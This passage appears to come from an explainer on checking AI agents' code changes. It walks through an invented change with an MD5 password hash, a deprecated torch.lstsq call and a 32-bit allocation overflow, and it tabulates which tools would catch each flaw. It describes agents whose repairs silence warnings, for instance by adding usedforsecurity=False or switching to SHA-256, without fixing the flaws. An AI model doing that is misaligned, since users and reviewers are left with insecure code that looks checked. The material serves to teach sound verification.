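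When an alert contradicted the task, the models tended to follow the alert and break the program. For example, a task may require MD5 to match an old system's checksums. An analyser may still object to MD5, and if the model switches to another hash, the old system rejects the new checksums. Stiévenart recommends filtering out such alerts and using the method with capable models on flaws that a small local change can fix.

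### Three flaws in one change

Suppose an agent proposes a change to a web service that lets users upload measurements. It adds two lines of Python in different files and a short C function:

```python
# flawed: MD5 for a password, then a deprecated call
stored = hashlib.md5(password.encode()).hexdigest()
X = torch.lstsq(B, A).solution[:A.size(1)]
```

```c
// flawed: whoever uploads the file chooses n
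uint32_t n = read_number(file);
uint32_t size = n * 4;
int32_t *buf = malloc(size);
for (uint32_t i = 0; i < n; i++) buf[i] = read_number(file);
```

The C code overflows even on a 64-bit machine, because it stores the size in 32 bits. This is an invented change on which nobody has run the tools, but the way each check works suggests what it would catch:

| Check | MD5 password | `torch.lstsq` | Allocation |
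|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Yes | No | No, it reads only Python |
| CodeQL | Probably | No | Perhaps, since the file is a visible source |
| Ordinary tests on current PyTorch | No | Yes, the call fails | No, if the sample files are small |
| Tests on PyTorch 1.9–1.12 with warnings as errors | No | Yes | No |
| Package audit | No | No | No |
| Attack test that reads the stored password | Yes | No | No |
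| AddressSanitizer and a file with a huge n | No | No | Yes |

The agent's first repairs may remove the warnings without removing the flaws. Bandit's message about MD5 suggests adding `usedforsecurity=False`, which is right for a checksum but only silences the alert on the password line. Switching to SHA-256 also silences the alert, but Blain and Noiseux recovered a six-letter password from its SHA-256 hash almost instantly with a precomputed table. A test that accepts only Argon2id hashes in the database would reject both repairs.

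If the agent renames `torch.lstsq` without swapping its arguments, the code may run without an error but return the wrong answer. A test can catch this by using matrices with a known exact solution and checking that A times X gives B.

The agent might guard the allocation with `n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int)`, which works when the program computes the size in the machine's full width. On a 64-bit machine, no 32-bit `n` is large enough to trigger the guard, so `size` still wraps around. If a file starts with 1,073,741,825, the program reserves four bytes, and AddressSanitizer stops the program when it tries to store the second number.
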